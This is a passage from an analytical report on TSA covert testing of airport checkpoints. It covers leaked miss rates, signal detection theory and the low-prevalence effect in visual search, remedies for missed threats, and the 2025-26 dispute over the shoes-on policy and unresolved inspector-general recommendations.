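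The e-mail may not have been the only leak. Clark Kent Ervin, a former DHS Inspector General, told the same committee that it fitted "a pattern" of TSA staff warning screeners, and named San Francisco and Jackson, Mississippi, according to AviationPros' *TSA Chief Promises to Protect Screeners*. In October 2008, DHS released a six-page summary of an investigation into tip-offs. The committee's chairman complained that the summary left out the findings, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Lawmaker wants more info on TSA's covert testing* (2008).

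Warning screeners about a test should usually make screening look better than it is, because they have a reason to look harder. The possibility of a warning is therefore more reason to doubt a low miss rate than a high one. If somebody did warn screeners before the 2015 tests, the true miss rate was probably even closer to 100 percent.

### Were the tests too hard?

Test difficulty can bias results in the opposite direction. Hawley's claim in 2007 that miss rates were high because the tests had become harder has some support. GAO reported the next year that the TSA had based its national tests on those of the FAA's red team, but had updated the items and made the tests harder. The local programme included basic, intermediate and advanced tests. The TSA did not plan to set performance measures for the hardest ones because it expected low pass rates.

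But a hard test is unfair only if it is harder than detecting a real attack. According to Frank, Hawley himself said that terrorists were focusing on items "easily available off grocery and hardware store shelves". If small bomb parts were the main danger, tests with small bomb parts were realistic, and the older tests with complete bombs had been too easy. Hawley's argument can explain why the miss rate rose, but it is a weak defence of a 75 percent miss rate at Los Angeles.

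How well the tests matched real threats depended on who designed them. Inspection used current intelligence and tested only attacks that would kill people if they succeeded. It generally avoided weaknesses that the TSA already understood well, so its results may leave out some of the worst gaps. Security Operations relied on its staff's judgement rather than on intelligence or formal risk assessments. Its tests concentrated on procedures that officers often got wrong, which probably raised the miss rate.

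Their judgement also left large gaps. GAO found that the TSA's 2016 risk assessment described 20 kinds of attack through PreCheck lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations chose for fiscal year 2017 involved such a lane. A detection rate from these tests is an average over the scenarios that staff chose, so screeners might do better or worse against the attacks that the TSA considered most likely.

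Even tests of the same scenario varied in difficulty. Headquarters sent the airports kits with some of the materials, such as imitation explosive, but about 80 local teams bought the rest and built the items themselves. TSA officials acknowledged that this could make an item easier or harder to find. Inspection avoids the problem by having specialists build every item and prepare it the same way for each test.

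### Does it matter that the 2015 testers were auditors?

Roth said that his testers had no special training, which Zenko took to mean that they were not especially skilled. That makes the 2015 result of 67 successes in 70 attempts more alarming, because an attacker would not need to be one of Pistole's "super terrorists" to do as well.

The auditors did have some advantages over an amateur attacker. Their office had years of experience with checkpoint audits, which may have helped it design the tests. Their bombs did not have to work, and they had no reason to fear prison or death. These advantages might explain why a nervous beginner would do somewhat worse, but probably not why officers found only three items.

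The 96 percent figure also covers less than the headlines implied. According to GAO, the auditors carried inoperable handguns and simulated explosives on their bodies. The figure is therefore evidence about body scanners, metal detectors and pat-downs, but almost no evidence about how well officers read X-ray images of bags.

### What the public figures leave out

None of the leaked miss rates comes with a false alarm rate, which matters most when the results are good. San Francisco's screeners faced constant covert tests and were "more suspicious", according to the TSA report that Frank described. Suspicious officers tend to search more bags, including harmless ones. Suppose two teams each find 80 percent of test items, but one searches 10 percent of harmless bags and the other 40 percent. The team that searches fewer harmless bags is better at recognising threats, but both would get the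 same score on a covert test. Without a false alarm rate, we can't tell which kind of team San Francisco had.

Most leaks also combine results for different items. The 2015 total does not show how many of the 67 misses were guns and how many were simulated explosives, although the two pose different problems for machines and officers.

A real attacker may also behave differently from a tester. Fear might give an attacker away. But an attacker can also wait for the best moment, while testers aim for a fair picture of ordinary screening. The DHS Office of Inspector General pointed out that people who want to get past security will look for times when the system is under stress, such as bad weather or staff shortages. An average miss rate could therefore overstate a nervous attacker's chance of getting through and understate a patient one's.

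### Why it is hard to say what went wrong

An overall miss rate also doesn't show which part of the checkpoint failed. If screening can stop an item on the body only when a machine raises an alarm and an officer then finds the cause, the detection rate is the share of items that trigger the alarm multiplied by the share of those that officers find. A detection rate of 20 percent could mean that the machine reacts to every item and officers find one in five, or that the machine reacts to only one in five and officers find all of those. Better pat-downs would raise the detection rate in the first case but not in the second.

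For years the TSA's national testers did not systematically record the causes of failures. They told GAO that a failure could have several causes, but they could usually name the main one when GAO asked about particular tests. They also declared a test invalid if they blamed faulty equipment, reasoning that the test item might have been badly made, in which case the machine should not have flagged it.

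This rule could make screening look much better than it was. Suppose that in 100 tests officers find 50 items and miss 30, while machines fail to react to the other 20. The true miss rate is 50 percent, but it falls to 37.5 percent if the 20 machine failures are excluded as "invalid" tests. TSA's *Report Encourages Process Improvements, Validates Testing Methodology* (2008) says covert testing "is not a test of how good our officers are". But if testers threw out the failures they blamed on machines, the remaining failures were mostly due to officers and their instructions.

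In the same statement, the TSA said that its testers had described failures in written reports and that it had now added a category for them to its database. GAO reported that by late 2010, testers could choose the reason for a result from a menu.

Testers also recorded a root cause on Security Operations' web form, but they struggled with its three main categories. An officer may not have known what to do (knowledge), may have done it badly (skill), or may not have thought it important enough (value). In fiscal year 2017, testers chose one of these more often than the other two, but GAO could not publish which. Headquarters testers said they picked that category by default once they had ruled out the others. An evaluation by the DHS Science and Technology Directorate that year found that testers were unsure what the categories meant.

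Clearer definitions would help only partly. If an officer skips part of a search, a tester who sees it happen once can't easily tell ignorance from carelessness. All three categories also describe the officer, so none fits a case where the scanner failed to react or the procedure itself was wrong. The TSA started work on better guidance but had suspended it by September 2018 because the programme was moving to Inspection.

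Recording which step failed is easier, and can be enough to fix a problem. The TSA analysed test results in early 2016 and found that X-ray operators had trouble with certain categories of objects. It then tried new procedures, such as having passengers take large electronics out of their bags, and detection improved in the trial.

### Which comparisons are sound?

Most results can't be compared across years, even within one programme, because the tests change. The TSA changed its local tests so much in 2013 that GAO did not compare earlier results with later ones.

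The Inspector General's tests in 2015 and 2017 are a closer match, but the number of tests in 2017 is not public, and the source's "ballpark" figure could mean that screeners missed either 80 or 90 percent. If there were 70 tests again and screeners missed 80 percent, the interval would be about 69 to 88 percent, and the improvement would probably be real. If they missed 90 percent, the interval would be about 81 to 95 percent, and chance could easily explain the change.

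Comparisons between airports are more reliable when one agency tests them all in the same period, as the TSA did in 2006. San Francisco's interval does not overlap with those of Los Angeles or Chicago, so its better result was not just luck. The difference between Los Angeles and Chicago is about as large as chance alone might produce, and the tests may have differed. Frank mentioned items under clothing and in bags at Los Angeles, but only in bags at Chicago.

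The public results do not settle whether private or federal screeners miss more. San Francisco's private screeners did well, but this is poor evidence that private screeners are better because it comes from one airport, and more tests there would not change that. The constant covert testing there might explain the difference by itself. Tip-offs might also explain it, given Ervin's allegation, although there is no public evidence that anyone warned the screeners before the 2006 tests. Roth's 2015 results were consistent across airports with private and federal screeners.

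## Why do trained screeners miss what they are looking for?

An officer at an X-ray screen can miss a bomb part because it looks like part of a radio. The officer can also notice something odd, decide it is probably nothing and let the bag through. Better training might fix the first problem, but the second depends on how much doubt an officer will tolerate before stopping the belt.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, has a separate measure for each problem. Sensitivity is how well an officer can tell threat bags from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the officer wants before stopping a bag.

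### Sensitivity and criterion

In the standard version of the theory, every bag gives the officer some amount of evidence of a threat. For harmless bags, the evidence varies around an average of zero with a standard deviation of one. For threat bags, it varies by the same amount around a higher average. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′. The officer stops every bag whose evidence exceeds the criterion, c. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, the false alarm rate is 1 − Φ(c) and the miss rate is Φ(c − d′).

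Suppose an officer has a sensitivity of 2.5 and a criterion of 1.25, halfway between the averages. The false alarm rate and the miss rate are then both about 11 percent. If the criterion increases to 2.2, false alarms fall to about 1 percent and misses rise to about 38 percent, even though the officer's eyesight and knowledge have not changed. The table shows the errors in 10,000 bags, 100 of which contain a threat, for these two criteria and a higher one.

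| Criterion | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmless bags stopped | Threats missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.6% | 10.6% | 1,046 | 11 | 1,057 |
| 2.2 | 1.4% | 38% | 138 | 38 | 176 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 72% | 10 | 72 | 82 |

The criterion in the last row produces the fewest errors at this prevalence, so an officer who only tried to be right as often as possible would miss almost three-quarters of the threats. That would be a terrible policy, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary search, but officers' daily experience encourages it. They see every false alarm and the delay it causes, and they hardly ever find out about a miss.

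### Rare items are easier to miss

In 2005, the visual attention researcher Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched artificial images somewhat like X-rays of bags. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Later studies, such as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), build on Wolfe's result.

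In a larger study by Wolfe's group in 2007, volunteers missed about 20 percent of threats when half of the bags contained one and over 40 percent when only 2 percent did, according to slides from ALERT, a security research centre at Northeastern University. The study also compared false alarms, which fell when threats were rarer, as would be expected if people want more evidence before they report a rare target.

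In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained TSA officers searched simulated bags and missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. They found rare threats more often after a period in which threats were common and they got feedback on their answers. Because the study made both changes at once, it could not show which of them helped. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reports that radiologists missed 12 percent of cancers when cancer was common in the images and 30 percent in the clinic, where it is rare.

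The most extreme results come from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-ray images of carry-on bags. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of these searches to measure how often players found each of 78 illegal items. Thirty of the items each appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent of bags, and players found those 27 percent of the time. They found items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags 92 percent of the time, according to Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013). Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

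Players in the game were expecting other items when they missed the rare ones. They can't have stopped expecting to find anything, because half of the bags contained something illegal. Airport officers are in a similar position, since pocket knives turn up far more often than guns, and guns far more often than bombs. But the rare items in the game were also different objects from the common ones, and players had less practice at recognising them, so a lack of sensitivity may explain some of the gap between 27 and 92 percent.

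### A stricter criterion or a shorter search?

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that as targets became rarer, people wanted more evidence before reporting one and gave up sooner when they had found nothing. Their sensitivity did not change. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion for judging each object and the quitting threshold, which determines how long the search goes on.

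Eye tracking supports the idea that searchers quit early. They look at fewer objects as targets become rarer, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters among similar ones. Without any help, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. They never looked at 18 percent of the targets, which leaves about 14 percent that they looked at but did not report.

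Some of the effect may also come from habit. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff argued that people who press the "no" key hundreds of times in a row start to press it too quickly, and found that volunteers rarely missed rare targets if they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with harder images, the effect remained even when people could correct an answer. Habit is therefore a poor explanation for misses in cluttered bags, which are hard to search.

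The best overall evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence of targets (1 to 30 percent) with a medium prevalence (40 to 60 percent). When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could be chance. Novices and professionals did not differ reliably.

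The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only their more striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked enough data to include.

The shift was also larger in experiments where people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some recent experiments, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. Airport officers get very little feedback on real bags, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for work like airport screening. But the shift grew as targets became rarer, and few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1 percent. Real bombs are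 much rarer than that, so the studies could also understate the effect at a checkpoint.

### Long shifts, impatient queues and second items

Classic experiments on vigilance, or sustained attention, often found that people got worse at watching a screen the longer they did it. But the signals in those experiments typically lasted less than two seconds, so anyone who looked away could miss one entirely, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the officer makes a decision.

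European Union rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, though no clear evidence supports that number. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, had screeners work through a simulated task for 60 minutes. One group took a ten-minute break after 20 minutes of screening and the other worked straight through. Neither group got worse over the hour, and the breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance. This makes tiredness an unlikely explanation for misses in the first hour, although an hour of simulation can't rule out fatigue later in a shift at a busy airport.

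Time pressure is a more plausible cause. GAO noted in 2000 that screeners faced passengers who disliked being screened or demanded faster action to avoid missing their flights. That pressure gives officers a reason to end each search early, leaving more of the bag unexamined. The experimental evidence is less clear. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable link between time limits and the size of the criterion shift, but tasks with strict limits also tended to use simpler images.

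Officers may also miss a second item after finding a first. Finding one target makes a person quicker to spot similar things and more likely to overlook different ones. In Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*, Mitroff compares this to a radiologist in "tumor mode" who would notice another tumour but miss a broken bone. The TSA has helped to pay for this research. This bias matters less if the first find leads to a thorough hand search of the whole bag than if the officer removes one object and sends the bag on.

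### The turnover of the 1990s

Prevalence mainly affects the criterion, whereas inexperience should affect sensitivity, because a new screener has seen few images of bomb parts. Before the TSA took over, most US screeners were new. GAO reported that annual staff turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent between May 1998 and April 1999, ranging from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year and still employed only 142 of them at the end. An earlier study had found that about 90 percent of the screeners at a typical checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

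The FAA and the airlines blamed low pay, poor benefits and stress. Many companies paid new screeners $6 an hour or less when the minimum wage was $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. Belgian screeners earned the equivalent of about $14.

None of the five other countries GAO visited had turnover much above 50 percent, and one had less than 5 percent. One of the five was the unnamed country whose screeners had found test objects at more than twice the American rate. The results fit the idea that experience helps, but screeners in most of these countries also had more training, and the checkpoints admitted only passengers with tickets. GAO said it could not determine whether any of these differences explained the better results.

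Turnover can't be the main cause of the misses across the whole record. The turnover figures are for the airlines' contractors, and miss rates stayed high after federal employees replaced them.

### What reduces misses?

The FAA's main technical remedy was threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it and then reveals that it was fake. The FAA hoped this would keep screeners alert, give them practice and measure their performance. By March 2000 the program was well behind schedule, with 30 machines on trial at six airports and plans to buy 1,380 more. Many countries now require the system.

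Becker and colleagues tested the same idea in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 images for the letter T, which appeared in a tenth of them. Adding 50 images with a T, or a block of 50 images in which half had one, helped students find more of the rare targets in the original 250. False alarms stayed at around 2 percent or less. The students also spent longer on images without a target, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

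Their second experiment showed that the benefit is limited. Students looked for two letters, T and O, and some saw only one of them in the extra images. Those students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggested a reason. The extra images drew students' eyes towards similar shapes but did not make them examine more objects in total. When the extra images included both letters, one four times as often as the other, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent.

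If projected images work the same way at airports, they will help officers find the kinds of threat in the image library but do little to help them find threats that look different. The benefit would probably also be smaller at an airport than in the laboratory, where students saw one extra image for every three to five ordinary ones. Projected images also cannot help with items on the body, because officers checking for those have no X-ray image to search.

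The other remedies have a mixed record:

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Bursts of common targets with feedback | More rare targets found, but also more false alarms |
| Ten-minute breaks | Less distress, no change in detection over an hour |
| Forced delay before answering | Did not remove the prevalence effect |
| Two people searching together | Helped in some experiments but not in others |
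| Filming people while they search | Better detection overall, same prevalence effect |
| Showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at | No improvement |

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts were the only one of seven remedies from Wolfe's group that worked. Becker and colleagues reviewed the studies of delays, paired searchers, filming and eye-tracking prompts. Telling people that they have missed targets when they haven't can also make them less complacent. The 2025 study of motivation and false feedback found that both this and giving people a reason to care about the task reduce the prevalence effect. But an airport that lied to its officers about their performance would soon lose their trust, and exaggerated feedback in a breast-screening experiment made people report too many targets.

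Training affects sensitivity instead. An FAA study found that screeners trained on computers detected dangerous objects more accurately than those who had classroom lessons. But by March 2000 the FAA had equipped only 36 of 79 planned airports with the computers, and some security companies refused to send staff to use one in a competitor's area.

Trainees may also learn too narrowly. Sixteen volunteers got better at spotting knives in X-ray images, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of different sizes, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. That is a serious problem when attackers can choose their own objects. A newer approach teaches people what harmless things look like, so that anything else stands out. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports four experiments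 in which novices learned 14 categories of permitted item, then searched simulated bags effectively. The method is promising because nobody has to predict the threat, but these results come from novices in a laboratory.

### Why did San Francisco do better?

Covert tests may themselves help screeners miss less, and the best-known example is San Francisco. Its private screeners missed about 20 percent of test items in 2006, a far lower share than screeners at Los Angeles or Chicago O'Hare. The leaked TSA report attributed this to testing screeners several times a day. The TSA said constant testing made screeners "more suspicious as well as more capable of recognizing (bomb) components", according to a USA Today passage that the security writer Schneier quoted in *New TSA Report* (2007).

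In signal detection theory, more suspicious screeners have a lower criterion, and more capable ones have a higher sensitivity. Without a false alarm rate, the test results don't show whether screeners are more suspicious or more capable.

Both claims are plausible. Several tests a day could make threats less rare, though still uncommon. If an officer looks at 1,000 bags in a day and three contain test items, the prevalence is 0.3 percent, which is above the level at which Airport Scanner players missed nearly three-quarters of items. Similarly, in a simulation of security camera monitoring, participants missed about 45 percent of threats when only two appeared in two hours, and fewer when threats were more frequent, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

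But San Francisco's screeners may have become good at passing tests rather than at finding bombs. People who see the same few simulated components every day learn to recognise them, and the experiments with letters and knives suggest that this learning helps little with objects that look different. Recognising the testers or getting tip-offs would also have improved the screeners' scores.

Supervision could explain part of the difference even if nothing changed in how screeners see threats. Gerald Berry, whose company employed the San Francisco screeners, said that everybody there knew they were "being watched and tested constantly". Being watched may have mattered as much as being tested, since volunteers detect more when researchers film them. The TSA report described O'Hare's checkpoints as too crowded and too wide for supervisors to monitor. The airports differed in layout, management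 and employer as well as in testing, so one good result can't show how much each contributed.

In 2007 the TSA extended daily covert tests to every US airport and, according to Police Magazine (2007), sent screeners who missed items to remedial training. If constant testing had been enough to produce San Francisco's result, screening should have improved everywhere. The Inspector General's 2015 results show little sign of improvement, although those tests used items on the body and San Francisco's often used bags. The TSA later found that local staff who ran such tests got flattering results. A fairer trial would have assigned frequent testing to some airports at random, then sent unfamiliar testers with unfamiliar items to every airport in the trial and counted the false alarms.

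### How much of a 95 percent miss rate can this explain?

The 2015 result does not demonstrate the prevalence effect, though psychologists sometimes cite it as if it did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* compares the 95 percent failure rate with the 30 percent of cancers that radiologists miss. The comparison is misleading because the experiments on prevalence concern images, while the auditors carried their items on their bodies. Officers mostly depend on a machine's alarm and then a pat-down to find such items. Officers who have patted down hundreds of harmless people may well search less carefully or dismiss what they feel, but this is only an analogy with the image experiments.

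Even for images, the measured effects are too small to explain a 95 percent miss rate. People miss 30 to 40 percent of rare targets in typical experiments and 73 percent of the rarest items in Airport Scanner. A stricter criterion could in theory raise the miss rate to 95 percent, but with a sensitivity of 2.5, the criterion would have to be about 4.1. Officers would then flag only about one harmless person in 60,000, far fewer than real checkpoints do.

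Officers' share of the misses can be estimated roughly by again assuming that a detection takes both an alarm from a machine and a successful search by an officer. If officers miss 40 percent of the items that set off an alarm, a total detection rate of 5 percent means that only about 8 percent of items set one off. If officers miss 73 percent, the figure is about 19 percent. Officers who never missed anything would have reduced the overall miss rate from 95 percent to between 81 and 92 percent. On these assumptions, the effects in the experiments account for 3 to 14 percentage points of the miss rate, and machines and procedures account for the rest.

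Human error would account for a larger share of the misses if officers perform pat-downs much worse than volunteers search images. At least one pat-down failed, in the test that ABC News described, but no public document divides the 67 misses among technology, procedures and human error.

Human limits could explain much more of what screeners miss in bags. Screeners at O'Hare missed about 60 percent of test items in 2006. People typically miss 30 to 40 percent of targets in experiments where targets are rare, but the O'Hare screeners also worked at crowded checkpoints with little supervision.

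## Why do known failures go unfixed?

Officers can't make up for a weak machine or a bad procedure by trying harder. Their managers have to buy a better machine or rewrite the procedure. More than once, managers have known about a weakness for months or years without fixing it. The latest case began with a popular decision about shoes.

### The shoes-on policy

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami. From 2006 the TSA made passengers take their shoes off at checkpoints, though it later exempted members of PreCheck. On 8 July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, let everyone else keep their shoes on too. She said her department was "fully confident" that newer technology and several layers of screening would keep travellers safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*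 (2026). The department also expected shorter waits and wanted to "increase hospitality for travelers", a phrase quoted in WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026).

Within weeks, Inspector General Joseph Cuffari's red team had found a problem at checkpoints that he thought too urgent to leave for the final report. On 26 August he sent Noem a "seven-day letter", according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth. Inspectors general rarely use these letters, which are named for the seven days the law gives an agency head to forward one to Congress.

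DHS still classifies the finding, but The Wall Street Journal reported the gist. According to a passage from the Journal quoted by Raw Story, some of the TSA's body scanners can't scan shoes, so the new policy had created a gap. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie Hid Report That Exposed Her Own Dangerous Blunder* summarises the same article but changes "some" to "most", so the Journal's wording is safer to use.

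DHS then raised the classification of the key finding to Top Secret, and in a memorandum of 18 September Noem limited access to 13 people. Nobody on the list worked in the TSA's leadership, and only two worked in Cuffari's office, which had made the finding. Anyone else needed Noem's written permission, CBS News reported. Cuffari asked her to lift the restriction so that his staff could discuss the problem with the TSA, but got no answer.

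The audit went ahead anyway. DHS sent no technical comments on the draft, and Cuffari issued the final report on 1 November. It made four recommendations, according to Particle.news' *DHS Watchdog Flags Security Gap After Noem Ended TSA Shoes-Off Rule*. The TSA had 90 days, until 30 January 2026, to state whether it agreed, what it would do and by when. Cuffari's office sent reminders in December, February and March. On 4 March he wrote to Ha Nguyen McNeill, the TSA's acting head, saying he had received no response, "written or oral".

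The recommendations were therefore "open and unresolved". An inspector general calls a recommendation unresolved until the agency and the auditors agree on a plan, and open until the auditors have evidence that the agency has carried out the plan. The agency may have done some of the work while a recommendation is still open and unresolved.

### Did DHS bury the finding?

Noem and her department denied it. On 3 March 2026, the day before Cuffari's memo, she told the Senate Judiciary Committee that DHS had already implemented all the recommendations and that the report contained "flawed data", according to *Grassley Questions Noem at DHS Oversight Hearing*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. IBTimes UK reported that DHS and TSA spokespeople called the report misleading. They said the shoes-on decision followed careful risk assessments, some from earlier administrations, and that more than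 1,000 red-team tests showed it had not made airports less safe.

Noem may have been right about the repairs. The TSA might have adopted the recommendations despite disliking the audit, fixed the gaps without completing the paperwork, or added another check that neither side can discuss in public. But auditors can't close a recommendation on an official's word, and Cuffari had asked for evidence and received none. The 1,000 tests are a poor substitute without a miss rate or any account of who ran them and what the testers carried, especially since the TSA's own tests have overstated its screeners' performance before.

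Noem also told the committee that nothing prevented Cuffari from briefing members of Congress. That is hard to reconcile with a memorandum that named three members and required her written permission for briefing any others. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, said that GAO could not obtain the report or reach TSA staff for its own review, according to CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* (2026).

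According to the letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, McNeill testified under oath that she had read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with its findings and recommendations. This complicates the claim that the TSA was uninformed. She may have read a version without the Top Secret finding, or someone may have given her access later. Either way, her testimony makes the missing response harder to excuse. It also conflicts with Noem's complaint about flawed data, since the official in charge of the checkpoints had accepted the findings.

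The department's silence may have had less to do with shoes than with a wider conflict with Cuffari, its watchdog, and it might well have ignored his letters on any subject. On 2 March he wrote to the leaders of three congressional committees that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office. *DHS GC Percival Letter* (Peters, 2026) includes a copy of his letter, which lists 11 disputes over access to records and secret programmes. Two of them arose in audits of the TSA, but the letter does not mention the checkpoint tests. The department's lawyer, James Percival, wanted Cuffari's office to justify its requests in more detail and suggested that it might otherwise go on "fishing expeditions". Cuffari replied that the law required no such justification.

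### After Noem

President Trump announced Noem's dismissal on 5 March, and Markwayne Mullin replaced her later that month. On 3 April Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that the TSA restore the old rule until the Inspector General had tested a fix. The TSA had still not sent its formal response.

The new policy stayed in place after the secretary changed. At a House hearing, Mullin told Representative Eli Crane, who called a classified briefing "very concerning", that the policy never put anyone at risk (Price, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’*, published on 18 November). Mullin's answer does not settle whether the TSA has since responded to the audit or closed the gap. The absence of an attack would not prove him right either, because attacks are so rare.

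### A repair process that had repaired nothing

The TSA has also had trouble acting on its own tests, even when nobody hid the results from it. In 2015 it set up the Security Vulnerability Management Process to deal with weaknesses that no single office could fix. Someone submits a weakness, and the officials overseeing the process assign it to an office, which works out a remedy. The officials close the case once the remedy is in place.

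Between 2015 and September 2018, the Inspection office submitted nine weaknesses that its covert testers had found. The process had formally resolved none of them, as Defense Daily's *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA’s Covert Testing Efforts* also reports. GAO found that the overseers sometimes took up to seven months to choose a responsible office, partly because the TSA had set no time frames or milestones.

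An office may have reduced a risk without formally closing its case, but seven months is a long time for no office to be responsible for a weakness that testers had already exploited. The delay probably arises because different specialists handle different parts of screening. If testers get an item past a scanner, the staff who buy scanners may want better software, those who write procedures may want an extra search, and those who train officers may want a new course. Each group has a sensible reason to wait for the others, since there is little point in teaching a procedure that is about to change, and without a deadline they can all wait indefinitely.

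Airports had even less obligation to act, because recommendations from local tests were not binding. The FAA had made a similar mistake in the 1990s, when its headquarters received the red team's reports but did not track whether the problems were fixed.

A recent audit found the same kind of lapse in how airport workers' badges are managed. The TSA failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports, and some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). The government had the information it needed, but nobody made sure the airports acted on it.

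Deadlines alone don't get failures fixed. The 2025 audit had a responsible agency and a 90-day limit, but the TSA missed that limit by months. An inspector general can recommend, remind and complain to Congress, but can't order an agency to change a procedure.

### How many recommendations are still open?

In June 2019, 39 security recommendations to the TSA were still open. They included most of the eight that the Inspector General had made after the 2017 checkpoint tests, only one of which the TSA had completed in 21 months. That April, Representative Elijah Cummings, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, had complained in the committee Democrats' *Newly Declassified Report Documents TSA’s Failure to Address Security Risks* (2019) of recommendations that "languished for years".

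More recent totals are less specific. In 2026 GAO counted 507 of its recommendations still open across DHS, on subjects ranging from disaster relief to computer systems. The count excludes recommendations that appear only in restricted reports, where many of those about checkpoints would be.

The number of open recommendations is only a rough guide to safety. A missing form and a scanner that misses weapons each count as one recommendation, and new ones are added as old ones are closed. It would be more useful to know how long the serious ones have been open, but the public can't tell which are serious when the recommendations are secret.

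### Spending without measured improvement

Lack of money may not fully explain slow repairs, because the TSA has also spent a lot without any measured gain. The Inspector General's audits of checked baggage screening in 2009 and 2014 found no improvement despite about $550 million of spending, with about $49 spent on equipment for every dollar spent on training.

The money was not necessarily wasted. New machines may have replaced worn-out ones and kept detection from falling, or the later tests may have been harder. A better machine can also leave the result unchanged. Suppose old machines flag 60 percent of test items and officers find half of the flagged items, so screening detects 30 percent. The new machines flag 75 percent but also raise more false alarms. If the busier officers find only 40 percent of the flagged items, screening still detects 30 percent.

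The Inspector General has also questioned whether the TSA's newer CT scanners for carry-on bags will meet the agency's needs. The TSA planned to spend more than $1.2 billion buying and maintaining them. According to HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA’s Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*, it risked spending over $700 million on systems that "may never fully meet operational mission needs". DHS agreed to all three of the Inspector General's recommendations for overseeing the purchase.

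Noem announced another $1 billion for checkpoint upgrades after Congress heard about the 2025 audit. Grassley asked her whether the money was meant to address the audit's findings. She answered only that checkpoints had gone more than a decade without a significant upgrade.

Buying machines is appealing for reasons that have little to do with detection. A purchase has a supplier, a budget and a delivery date, and anyone can count the machines that arrive. Because detection rates are classified, an agency can show the public what it bought but not whether the purchase worked.

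### Who needs to know?

The TSA has good reason to keep some findings secret. A gap in one type of scanner exists wherever the TSA uses that type. An attacker could exploit it the day after reading about it, while the TSA might need months to replace the hardware. Testers who knew their findings would be published might also describe failures more vaguely or avoid looking for the worst ones. Secrecy is harder to justify for old results and for gaps the agency has closed.

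But this is a reason to keep a finding from the public, not from the people who run the checkpoints. TSA managers routinely handle classified test results. The September 2025 restriction cut them off from Cuffari's auditors and failed to keep the finding secret. By the end of February 2026, a newspaper had published the gist of it, while Cuffari's staff still could not discuss it properly with the agency that had to fix the problem. In *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Endangering Nation’s Aviation Security* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, asked that Cuffari be allowed to brief the committee and that the TSA explain whether it had closed the gap.

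Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to demand fixes. International Airport Review's *Disturbing TSA failures* reported that members of Congress called the results of the 2017 tests "disturbing", but the eight recommendations stayed secret. When the TSA later said it had completed one of them, journalists and passengers could not judge whether it was the most important or the easiest.

Publicity is not always needed to prompt changes, though, and it does not always succeed. In 2015 Jeh Johnson ordered changes before the test results leaked, and in 2026 months of bad headlines did not bring back the old shoe rule. Secrecy is a good explanation for the delay between the auditors and the TSA, but a poor one for Mullin's decision to keep the policy, because he defended it after the gist had become public.

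### The pressure for short queues

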